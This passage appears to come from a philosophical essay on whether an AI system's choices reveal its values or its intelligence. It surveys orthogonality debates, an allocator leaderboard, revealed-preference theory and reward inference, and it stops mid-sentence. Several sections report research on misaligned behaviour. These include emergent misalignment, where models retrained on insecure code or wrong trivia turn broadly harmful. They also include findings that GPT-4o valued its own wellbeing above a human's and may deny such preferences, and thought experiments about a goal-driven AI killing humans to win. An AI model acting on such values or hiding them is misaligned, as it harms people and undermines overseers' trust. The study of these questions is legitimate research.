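Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argued that the standard case for catastrophic AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. That case combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon accepted each claim separately. But they thought that a system would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. They argued that the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, which finds good means to a given end.

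They compared a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a child may let the child win so that both enjoy the game, or may feel obliged to stop and attend to something more important. On this account, a system that never evaluates whether films are worth funding lacks an ability that people have, however well it funds them. The military comparison is imperfect because the general still assumes that the war is worth winning.

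Müller and Cannon imagined a program with a superhuman ability to win at Go. People who fear such a program assume that it could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. They do not expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon thought this limit on what it could realise was arbitrary, because a program that can look beyond the board to its power supply and its opponents should also be able to ask whether its goal is a good one.

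In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replied that the program could consider all these thoughts but would not accept them all. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", then it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. If "better" refers to some other standard, such as the Ten Commandments, the program can accept that killing everyone would violate that standard and still go ahead, because its only goal is to win.

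Like Arbital, Häggström thought that a paperclip maker would normally keep its goal, because it would judge any change by how many paperclips resulted. He described an exception in which a more powerful system orders the paperclip maker to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. If the paperclip maker refuses, the powerful system will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the paperclip maker obeys, it will get 10¹⁷ paperclips, so it changes its goal for the sake of paperclips. Even this reflection on its goal is instrumental, and Häggström could hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal.

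Häggström admitted that his reply fails if the argument from moral realism is sound. He used the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combined claim that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. If this is true, the paperclip maker would give up paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a superintelligent system could not give them up, and he had answered that a system that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

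Häggström's reply still answers the charge of ambiguity. A system with enough instrumental intelligence could consider electricity, opponents and ethics without giving up its goal, so the argument for AI risk can use "intelligence" in one sense throughout. Müller and Cannon could reserve "general intelligence" for something richer, but this would not help much in judging the film-buying system. It may have considered whether films are worth 30 units and concluded that they are, but its payments would look the same if it had never considered the question.

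### Ranking models as allocators

Whether more capable AI systems choose better priorities is partly an empirical question, but it is hard to test. *Architectural Wisdom* points out that there are benchmarks for intelligence but, at best, only evidence from particular cases for wisdom. Scoring priorities also requires first deciding which ones are good.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, put 20 language models in charge of distributing work among 12 recipients. The recipients were smaller language models, and the work consisted of quiz questions and mathematics problems. In each round the allocator chose a recipient for a task, saw how it did, and received updated figures for efficiency and fairness. Efficiency is the return on investment, meaning the number of correct answers divided by the total cost, and longer answers cost more. Fairness depends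 on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of tasks and rises towards 1 as a few recipients get most of them. The score multiplies the two:

SWF score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment

DeepSeek-V3-0324 came first with 30.13, although it ranked 25th on Arena, a leaderboard based on which chatbot answers people prefer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, joint first on Arena, came 19th as an allocator. GPT-5-High, second on Arena, came last with 17.97. Across all 20 models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.6, so models that people liked better in conversation tended to be worse allocators by this measure.

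GPT-5-High scored lower than DeepSeek-V3-0324 on both efficiency (44.26 against 53.89) and fairness (0.415 against 0.594). Shi and colleagues found that most models put efficiency ahead of equality, but a stronger preference for one over the other would not explain lower scores on both, so the scores alone don't show that stronger models have worse priorities. GPT-5-High may have misjudged the recipients, since Shi and colleagues also found that the top chat models relied more on the ratings they received for each recipient at the start and less on how the recipients then performed. Alternatively, it may have aimed at correct answers and paid little attention to their cost.

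Simply choosing recipients at random scored 27.63, better than 15 of the 20 models. Two other simple rules beat every model. Always giving the next task to the recipient with the fewest so far scored 36.46, and favouring the recipients with the best returns scored 31.24. Shi and colleagues multiplied fairness by efficiency so that an allocator could not do well by sacrificing either, yet favouring the best returns beat every model with a fairness figure of only 0.250. The recipients had no needs for the allocator to meet, and "welfare" here means the number of tasks a recipient gets, so the leaderboard cannot show whether a model would put urgent needs first.

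The results also depended on the instructions. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Threatening ten models with penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6.26. A different prompt might therefore have produced a different ranking.

### Narrow retraining that changes conduct broadly

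Other experiments change how a model behaves and look at what else changes. "Emergent misalignment" is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a model is retrained on a narrow task. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) retrained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They trained some copies on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, adapted from Betley and colleagues (2025).

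They then gave the models 320 prompts on subjects such as stereotypes, insults and crime. They scored the answers from 0 for harmless to 1 for overtly harmful and counted only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, so the scores don't measure how harmful a typical answer was. The original models averaged 0.07, the models trained on wrong trivia 0.71 and the models trained on insecure code 0.39. Further training on correct answers and secure code reduced the last two averages to 0.43 and 0.24, respectively. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes similar experiments with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Researchers in this area usually test models with a small set of open prompts, such as asking what the model would do as world leader.

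The retrained models in the GPT-4.1 experiment also described themselves as more harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 on average and the code models at 0.36, while the original models' ratings were close to zero. The retrained models resemble the amoralist, who can say which actions are wrong and does them anyway. But a model that had learned to play a villain would also call itself a villain, even if it did not understand why villainy is wrong. After the corrective training, the two smaller models rated themselves much less harmful than their answers showed.

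If the models became morally worse without becoming less intelligent, this would support the view that intelligence and goodness are independent. Vaugrante and colleagues tested harmfulness, intentions, self-assessment and moral attitudes but not general ability, so their results do not show how much capability the models kept. An ordinary knowledge test might not show this either, because a model trained to give wrong answers could fail the test while still being able to give the right ones.

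*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect of training on insecure code to the erosion of internal structures that define a model's alignment. This suggests that a model's good conduct depends on structures that later training can erode even when nobody is trying to change the model's values.

The breadth of the change is harder to reconcile with complete independence. Training models to get trivia wrong made them harmful in general, and training them to get it right partly reversed this, so correctness and good conduct seem to be connected in these models. Railton might have expected something similar. But the connection could come from the human writing the models learned from, if people who give false or dangerous answers in it tend to have other faults too. In that case the models would have learned a pattern in how people behave without discovering what matters.

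### Trained models and ideal reasoners

An observer who judges a model's intelligence by its priorities needs evidence that the two are correlated. Experiments like these could provide that evidence, but only for the kinds of model that developers currently build. Larger models also tend to have more coherent preferences, but coherent priorities can still be bad.

The argument from moral realism is about much better reasoners than current models. Its supporters can say that a current model with bad priorities has not yet discovered the relevant truths, and is no more evidence against the argument than a pupil's mistakes are against arithmetic. A model with excellent priorities would do little to support the argument either, because its developers probably trained it to have them.

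A more informative test would be to give several systems different priorities, let them reflect on and revise these, and see whether the priorities became more alike as the systems' abilities grew. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of an intermediate possibility, that goals may settle at one of several end points rather than almost anywhere or all in the same place. If systems that started with very different goals all eventually ranked preventing malaria above restoring films, this would be some evidence that good reasoners agree about what matters. Language models are poor subjects for such a test because most learn from much the same human writing and could agree for that reason alone.

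## The view that choices reveal values

Economists often infer what people want from what they buy. The same approach could be applied to the film-buying system by checking whether its purchases at several prices are consistent with one another. If they are, the system acts as if it had values, in a sense economists have defined exactly, and its purchases are evidence of those values.

### Revealed preference

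The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by assuming that consumers maximised utility, a number that represents how much someone values an outcome. Nobody could measure utility directly, so Samuelson started from the purchases instead. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, economists call the first bundle "revealed preferred" to the second.

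Let p · x be the cost of bundle x at prices p. An agent that buys x at prices p reveals a preference for x over every other bundle y with p · y ≤ p · x. Samuelson's requirement is that an agent that bought x when it could have afforded y should not buy y on another occasion when it could afford x. A single purchase can't violate this requirement, because it applies to pairs of purchases.

Suppose our system has 100 units in each of two months and can split them between nets and films. In January a net costs 1 unit and a film costs 2, and the system buys 20 nets and 40 films. In February a net costs 2 units and a film costs 1, and it buys 40 nets and 20 films. It spends all 100 units each month. But the February bundle would have cost only 40 + 2 × 20 = 80 units in January, and the January bundle would have cost only 2 × 20 + 40 = 80 units in February. So in each month the system could have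 bought the other month's bundle and had 20 units left for more nets or films. If it always values having more, no fixed ranking of bundles can explain both purchases.

Contradictions can also run through a chain, as with the system that preferred films to nets, vaccines to films and nets to vaccines. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) covers chains as well as pairs. Write x R y if the agent bought x when it could have afforded y, or if a chain of such purchases leads from x to y. If x R y, GARP requires that the agent never bought y when x would have cost strictly less. The word "strictly" matters because an agent may value two bundles equally and buy either when they cost the same.

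### Afriat's theorem

According to Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, as stated in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that every purchase maximises within its budget. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less utility.) An agent that passes the test therefore behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, and nobody could use those purchases to show that it wasn't.

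The proof includes a way to build the function. Each purchase t gets a utility u_t and a positive number λ_t, which is the value of an extra unit of money at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t · p_t · (x_s − x_t)

At January's prices, the February bundle cost 20 units less than the January one, so February's utility must be lower than January's by at least 20 times January's λ. The same inequality with the months exchanged requires January's utility to be lower than February's, so no utility values can satisfy both inequalities.

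Now suppose the system had bought 60 nets and 20 films in January, and 20 nets and 60 films in February. Each bundle would have cost 140 units in the other month, so the inequalities are easy to satisfy. If we set both utilities to 100 and both λs to 1, Afriat's construction gives a utility equal to the smaller of n + 2f and 2n + f, where n is the number of nets and f the number of films. In January, no affordable bundle has n + 2f above 100, so none has a utility above 100, and the bundle the system bought has a utility of exactly 100. The same reasoning applies to February, with nets and films swapped.

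Many other functions fit these two purchases equally well, and passing the test on only two purchases is weak evidence. The system could not have afforded either month's bundle in the other month, so it never had to choose between them. At these prices, an agent fails only if it spends no more than a third of its budget on the cheaper good in each month. An agent that split its money at random, with every split equally likely, would pass eight times out of nine.

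### Measuring inconsistency

GARP either holds or fails, but some failures are worse than others. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how bad a failure is by shrinking the budgets. For a share e between 0 and 1, we count x as revealed preferred to y only if p · y ≤ e × (p · x). As e falls, fewer of the bundles the agent rejected count as affordable, and contradictions disappear. The index is the highest e at which none remain.

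In the contradictory example, each rejected bundle would have cost 80 out of 100 units. At e = 0.9, the system could still have afforded each one with its reduced budget of 90, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.79, it could have afforded neither, so the contradiction disappears. The boundary is 0.8, which is the system's index. The consistent pair has an index of 1. Economists interpret the shortfall from 1 as waste, meaning that an agent with an index of 0.8 could have satisfied its own preferences equally well with up to a fifth less money.

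The index can miss a contradiction when costs tie exactly. Suppose the system buys 20 nets and 40 films in January as before, but 33⅓ of each in February. The February bundle would have cost exactly 100 in January, and the January bundle would have cost 80 in February, so GARP fails. Yet shrinking the budgets by any amount makes the February bundle unaffordable in January, which removes the contradiction, so the index is 1. Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids the problem, because exact ties then have zero probability.

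He describes an alternative measure, based on how much money a trader could in principle extract from the agent. In the original example, a trader could buy each bundle for 80 units in the month the system did not want it and sell it for 100 in the month it did, for a total profit of 40 units.

### Consistency and bad aims

GARP uses only prices and quantities, so the result doesn't depend on what the goods are. We could replace the nets with crates of malarial mosquitoes and the films with cans of poison for village wells. An agent that bought 60 crates and 20 cans, and then 20 crates and 60 cans, would still have an index of 1. Andrews makes the same point about a stricter test that covers beliefs as well as preferences: the beliefs and utility function of a model that passes it "could be terrible".

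A system that spends everything on films passes the consistency test whatever the prices are, and so does one that spends everything on nets. So neither the observer who called the film-buying system bad nor the system's defenders can use consistency to support their case.

A system can also pass without weighing one good against another. Suppose the operator has told it to spend 70 per cent of every budget on nets and 30 per cent on films. It will never violate GARP, because these purchases maximise n^0.7 × f^0.3, where n and f are the quantities of nets and films. A simple spending rule can therefore produce the same purchases as a considered view about the relative worth of films and nets. Calling this function the system's "values" is harmless if the aim is to predict its spending, but misleading if the system would drop the rule as soon as the operator did.

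Failing the test would give some support to the observer who called the system unintelligent, since an agent that contradicts itself wastes money by its own standards. But the test assumes the agent's preferences stay the same from one purchase to the next. If the system read a report on malaria between January and February, each purchase may have been sensible at the time.

### Early tests on language models

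Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this kind of test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly varying prices. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Each set of 25 tasks produced one index, and Chen and colleagues ran 100 sets for each pair of goods, for 10,000 tasks in all.

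The average index was above 0.997 for every pair of goods, according to Andrews. Shrinking the budgets by less than a third of one per cent would therefore typically remove the contradictions. The model was more consistent than the representative sample of 347 Americans to whom Chen and colleagues gave the same tasks. Its scores fell considerably when the researchers stated the same prices as points per unit of a good instead of units per point, or offered 11 set options instead of a free split.

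This is a far better test than two purchases, but it is still simple. Andrews notes that it involved only two goods at a time and relatively few budgets, and that contradictions would be easier to find in richer settings. The model was also instructed to act as "a human decision maker", so the consistent preferences may have been those of the role it was playing.

A high index implies little about goodness, as the division of money with a stranger again shows. Chen and colleagues fitted the model's choices with a formula in which a weight α, between 0 and 1, represents how much the chooser cares about its own payment. An agent with α = 1 keeps all the money and is still perfectly consistent.

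### Utility Engineering

Budgets and prices cover only goods that someone can buy. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models about a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and showed pairs of them to 23 models. The models had to answer "A" or "B" for the outcome they would prefer. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each one.

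They then looked for utilities that would predict these frequencies. Their formula treats the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average μ with variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If x's average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The better a single set of utilities predicts all the choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

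More capable models had more coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found a correlation of −0.77 between accuracy and the error of the fitted utilities. Circular preferences also became rarer. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The more capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

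The most capable models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now old. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) varied the details of such forced choices and concluded that earlier claims of coherence may have been overstated, although models with time to reason were less incoherent.

If the trend holds, incoherent priorities would be some evidence of low capability, because the two went together in these models. The trend gives no reason to treat unpleasant priorities the same way. Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between goods, and some of the coherent models' rates were very unpleasant.

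For each good X, they fitted a curve for the utility of having N units of it:

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X

Two quantities are equivalent if their utilities are equal. Suppose that the curves for lives saved in two countries have the same slope, a = 1, and that the second country's b is higher by 2.3. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, ten lives in the first country are then worth one life in the second. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

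The exact exchange rates are less reliable than the ranking behind them. One of the rates for the wellbeing of named individuals came out at 6.4 × 10²¹, which is hard to accept as anyone's considered judgment. This may be partly because utility is fitted to the logarithm of quantity. If the fitted curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.02, making up a gap of 1 in utility takes e^50 times as many units, or about 5 × 10²¹. A small error in fitting a flat curve can therefore produce an enormous exchange rate.

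The experiment has a more basic limit as evidence of how a model would spend money. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that asking a model which outcome it prefers mainly collects stated preferences. A model that answers "A" doesn't give anything up or cause the outcome it chose. It might consistently say that it prefers fewer malaria deaths to more restored films and still choose the films when it has money to spend.

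### The portfolio experiments

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied a narrower choice but measured it more directly. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and to reply with a single letter.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score for every token it could produce, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. At the standard setting, the odds of "A" against "B" are e raised to the difference between their scores, so a difference of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1. Buchanan and Foster point out that economists have long used this formula for human choices, though economists have to estimate the scores. Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly for the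 seven models with publicly available weights. For the other five, they estimated the odds mainly from repeated answers.

All twelve models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects. Their preferences were rarely circular. On an index where 1 means no circles, the lowest score was 0.857 and four models scored 1.000. But when both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one of the two positions. An unbiased model would give each letter half the probability and score 1, and nine of the twelve scored below 0.1. This bias costs an investor nothing when the portfolios are identical, and the researchers corrected for it elsewhere by asking each question in both orders.

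They then summarised each model's attitude to risk in one number, β, by fitting the utility

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A positive β means that the model dislikes risk. All twelve were positive, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. The difference is large enough to change decisions. Suppose that one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. R is 464 for the first and 1,369 for the second. With β = 0.003 the riskier portfolio is better, by 7.9 to 6.6. With β = 0.011 the safer one is better, by 2.9 to −3.1.

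Neither model's choice is a mistake, because no calculation settles how much return should compensate for a given risk. The two could be equally good at arithmetic and still invest differently. The choice between films and malaria nets is similar, except that many people think it has a morally right answer.

Buchanan and Foster also trained one model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards two target attitudes to risk, one almost indifferent to it and one more cautious. Its choices then closely matched the targets. A stable, measurable preference may therefore be one that somebody deliberately trained into the model. The experiments used models that answered without reasoning first, and a system that deliberates before spending money might choose differently.

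### Sen's objection: menus and norms

In the 1990s the economist Amartya Sen argued that no test of consistency can work from choices alone, because reasonable choices often depend on which other options are available. A dinner guest who wants an apple may politely leave the last one in the bowl but take one if there are two. The guest is following an ordinary rule of good manners, but the choices look contradictory to someone who sees only the choices.

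A menu can also carry information. Someone might gladly accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but decline if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine changes what the guest knows about the host.

The film-buying system could have a reason like the dinner guest's. Suppose its supplier has only 100 units' worth of nets in stock and other charities are waiting. The system buys 70 units' worth, leaving some for the others, and spends its remaining 30 units on films. The next month the supplier has plenty of nets, so the system spends all 100 units on them. An observer who saw only the prices and the purchases would conclude that the system's priorities were inconsistent.

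A defender of revealed preference can reply that the options were different. The January option was really "100 units of nets, leaving none for anyone else", and describing it that way removes the contradiction. This is a fair reply, but observers have to know about the norm before they can describe the option correctly, and they can't learn it from the purchases. If observers may redescribe options however they like, no choices will ever contradict each other, since they can always count the January nets and the February nets as different goods.

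Sen's argument doesn't justify every effect of the menu. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and risk, and checked whether the odds between the original two stayed the same. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. No rule of manners seems to apply to such an option, and it seems to give an investor no useful information. A model might conceivably take it as a hint about what the questioner wants, but it seems more likely that the models handle lists unreliably, especially since those with the strongest position bias also tended to have the largest shifts. The extra option mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original portfolios to the other, not which one it preferred, so it would change the final choice mainly when the two were close.

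### Hausman's objection: beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Romeo drinks poison because he believes Juliet is dead. She is alive, so he gives up a life with her, but nobody would infer that he preferred death to that life.

The same problem arises for the nets. Suppose that restoring the films is worth 1 to the system, that 30 more units of nets are worth V if they reach people who need them, and that the system thinks the probability of this is p. It chooses the films if p × V is less than 1. If p is 0.9, the choice shows that V is below about 1.1, so the system cares about protecting those people hardly more than it cares about restoring the films. If p is 0.01, a system that cared 99 times as much about protecting those people as about restoring the films would make the same choice.

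GARP doesn't cover this because it assumes the agent knows what is in each bundle it chooses. Andrews describes a further test, based on a 2015 theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, for choices whose results depend on uncertain events. An agent passes if and only if some set of probabilities, together with some concave utility function for money, would explain all its choices. Andrews found no published results of such a test on language models. A pass would show only that some beliefs and preferences fit the model's choices, and the model might have different ones.

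### Eliciting beliefs separately

One answer to Hausman is to ask a model for its beliefs separately from its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* with four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They gave a model the facts of a case and asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. Separately, they gave it the same facts and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

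They then looked for the three losses (for a false alarm, a missed illness and deferring) that would best explain the decisions, given the probabilities. Suppose that a model puts the probability of illness at 0.3 and treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, diagnosing illness has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The model should diagnose illness unless deferring has a loss below 0.7. A second model that put the probability at 0.6 and treated both errors as equally bad would also diagnose illness, at an expected loss of 0.4 against 0.6. Because both models make the same diagnosis, we also need their probabilities to begin to tell them apart.

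Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched those of a perfectly rational agent using the model's probabilities and each set of costs. For the last column, the researchers included the model's earlier probability in the question and refitted the costs.

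| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its probability in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models described their own priorities badly, often exaggerating how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. The fitted penalties matched the models' decisions much better, but the researchers had the advantage of choosing them to fit those same decisions. Some of the agreement was also easy to achieve, because the models almost always deferred in certain tasks, and a very low penalty for deferring explains that without revealing much else.

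The probability a model states when asked may differ from whatever guides its decision. To test how much this would matter, Yamin and colleagues added random errors that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% on average. The median estimated cost ratios changed by at most 2.5%. Small random misreporting is therefore not an important problem, but a model that systematically overstated its confidence could still distort the estimates.

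Yamin and colleagues' attempts to change the models' decisions are the part of their study most relevant to Hausman's objection. If beliefs and preferences are separate, telling a model the true probability should change its beliefs but not its preferences. On that assumption, they calculated how much each model's decisions should improve, but the predictions failed, correlating at −0.26 with the actual improvements. When they let the preferences change too, the correlation rose to 0.75. Seeing an explicit probability made the models act as though deferring had become worse compared with making an error.

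Telling a model which costs to use worked more as expected. Predictions that held its beliefs fixed had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used the costs the model had adopted, which often differed slightly from those in the instruction.

Hausman's objection can be answered in practice, at least in part. Researchers can collect evidence about a model's beliefs from sources other than its choices, and use it to describe the model's priorities better than the model's own reports do. But these models' priorities changed with the information in the question, so an observer would have to decide which version of the question reveals their real priorities.

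The operator of the film-buying system could use the same method. The operator would ask the system in one session how many cases of malaria another 30 units of nets would prevent, and in other sessions let it spend the money at various prices. If it estimated that the nets would prevent many cases but kept buying films, underestimating the nets would no longer be a good explanation for its choices. A fondness for films would be more likely, unless the system knows what nets do but is bad at turning that knowledge into a plan.

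## The view that choices alone cannot separate values from ability

Even after an operator has established that the film-buying system knows nets prevent malaria, the system may be buying films because it cares little about malaria, or because it cares a great deal and plans badly. Critics of revealed preference argue that no amount of watching what it buys could show which explanation is right.

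Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this criticism into formal results in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about the reverse situation, in which an AI system watches people and tries to work out what they want, but their basic proof applies to any agent.

### Planners and reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, from the behaviour it would explain. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with that rule already given. The inverse method is useful when nobody can write down exactly what they want. It also lets a machine do better than the person it learned from, because it can learn a driver's aims, for example, without copying the driver's mistakes.

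Most of these methods assume that the person acts optimally, or optimally apart from random slips. But people also repeat mistakes because they forget things, plan only a few steps ahead or believe something false. A method that ignores this will infer a preference from a habitual error. For example, it would infer that someone who always underestimates how long the journey to work takes prefers to arrive late.

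Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treated behaviour as the product of two unknowns. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. The agent's skill, biases and false beliefs all belong to the planner. In symbols,

p(R) = π

The two observers of the film-buying system agree about its policy π, or at least about the small part of it they have seen. The one who called the system unintelligent blames its planner p, and the one who called it bad blames its reward function R.

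According to the first theorem, for any policy π and any reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann called this proof trivial, but the theorem means that an agent's behaviour, however admirable or appalling, cannot rule out any reward function unless we assume something about the planner. They compared this to Hume's principle that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" without a further premise.

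The theorem matters to anyone who has to act on a guess about what an agent wants. Suppose the operator takes over the 100 units and tries to spend them as the system would want, without knowing whether it cares only about nets or only about films. Spending everything on one could be completely wrong. Splitting the money equally guarantees that 50 units go to the right cause and 50 to the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind, which Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy, there is a possible reward function that makes its shortfall at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have.

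### Five explanations of the same split

The table applies this to a single month in which the system spends 70 units on nets and 30 on films. Armstrong and Mindermann call explanations like the first three "degenerate". A sensible observer might offer either of the last two.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 for the 70/30 split, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
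| Anti-greedy | −1 for the 70/30 split, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Chooses the 70/30 split whatever the reward function |
| Competent film lover | Values both nets and films, with diminishing returns | Finds the best split |
| Poor estimator | Values only lives saved | Overestimates how many lives films save |

The greedy explanation is that the system wanted to make exactly this payment and is a perfect planner. Under this explanation it can never make a mistake, because whatever it does is by definition what it values. The anti-greedy explanation is that it hated the payment more than any alternative and is the worst possible planner. The indifferent explanation is that it has no values to praise or condemn.

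The film lover could be maximising n^0.7 × f^0.3, the function of nets and films that also fits a fixed 70/30 spending rule.

Suppose the poor estimator has 100 units to divide between nets and films. The first unit spent on nets saves one life, and the benefit of each further unit falls steadily to zero at the hundredth. Films save nobody, but the system estimates from the number of grateful viewers that they save 0.3 lives per unit. It buys nets until another unit would save only 0.3 lives, at the seventieth, and spends the other 30 units on films. Spending all 100 units on nets would have saved about 50 lives, about 4.5 more than this split saves.

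The film lover is good at planning and possibly bad, while the estimator means well and gets its sums wrong. Their payments are identical.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor does not rule out the first three explanations, even though these may seem contrived. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces its planner and reward function, much as Legg and Hutter measured the complexity of environments.

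Suppose the shortest program for the system's policy is 10,000 bits long. Any explanation of the policy also produces the policy, once we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than 10,000 bits, or we could use it to write a shorter program for the policy. The indifferent explanation consists of the policy plus short instructions to set every reward to zero and ignore the rewards. If those instructions take 50 bits, the total is 10,050, which is close to the minimum. The greedy and anti-greedy explanations are almost as short, since their reward functions only have to check whether an action is the one the policy prescribes.

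Preferring simpler explanations also does not let us tell a set of values from its exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs again before using them, the behaviour stays the same. These two changes add almost nothing to the length of a program, so the explanation that the system loves films and is good at getting them is about as simple as the explanation that it hates films and is equally bad at avoiding them.

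These arguments show that degenerate explanations are about as simple as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the true explanation of a person's behaviour would be more complicated than the degenerate ones. They pointed to an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to state how large this bias is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This extra information makes the explanation longer, because knowing everything a person would do doesn't reveal how far each action fell short of what that person wanted.

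The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for some machines. A chess program may contain an explicit scoring rule and a standard search procedure. Its true explanation would then be short, and comparing explanations by simplicity would produce a tie. A language model has no such clearly labelled parts, so it is probably more like a person in this respect.

The argument also depends on the choice of programming language. The length of the shortest program for an explanation differs between two languages by at most a fixed number of bits, the number needed to describe one language in the other, but that number can be enormous. Someone could design a language in which "0" stands for the film lover's planner and reward function, and every other explanation takes millions of bits. Occam's razor would then favour that planner and reward function.

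Armstrong and Mindermann excluded such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, which have short programs for a few basic operations, such as reversing the sign of a reward function and finding the action with the highest reward. They acknowledged that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. This is a real gap, but it is hard to see how an observer could exploit it. Someone who chose a language because it made the film lover simple would need a reason for that choice, and the obvious one would be a prior belief that the system loves films.

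Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time does not help, because the indifferent planner can run about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would exclude the three explanations at the top of the table, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

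### The noisy-choice model

Researchers rarely consider every conceivable planner. They often assume that the agent tends to choose better options but sometimes slips, and that costly slips are rarer than cheap ones. If r(a) is the reward for option a, the standard formula is

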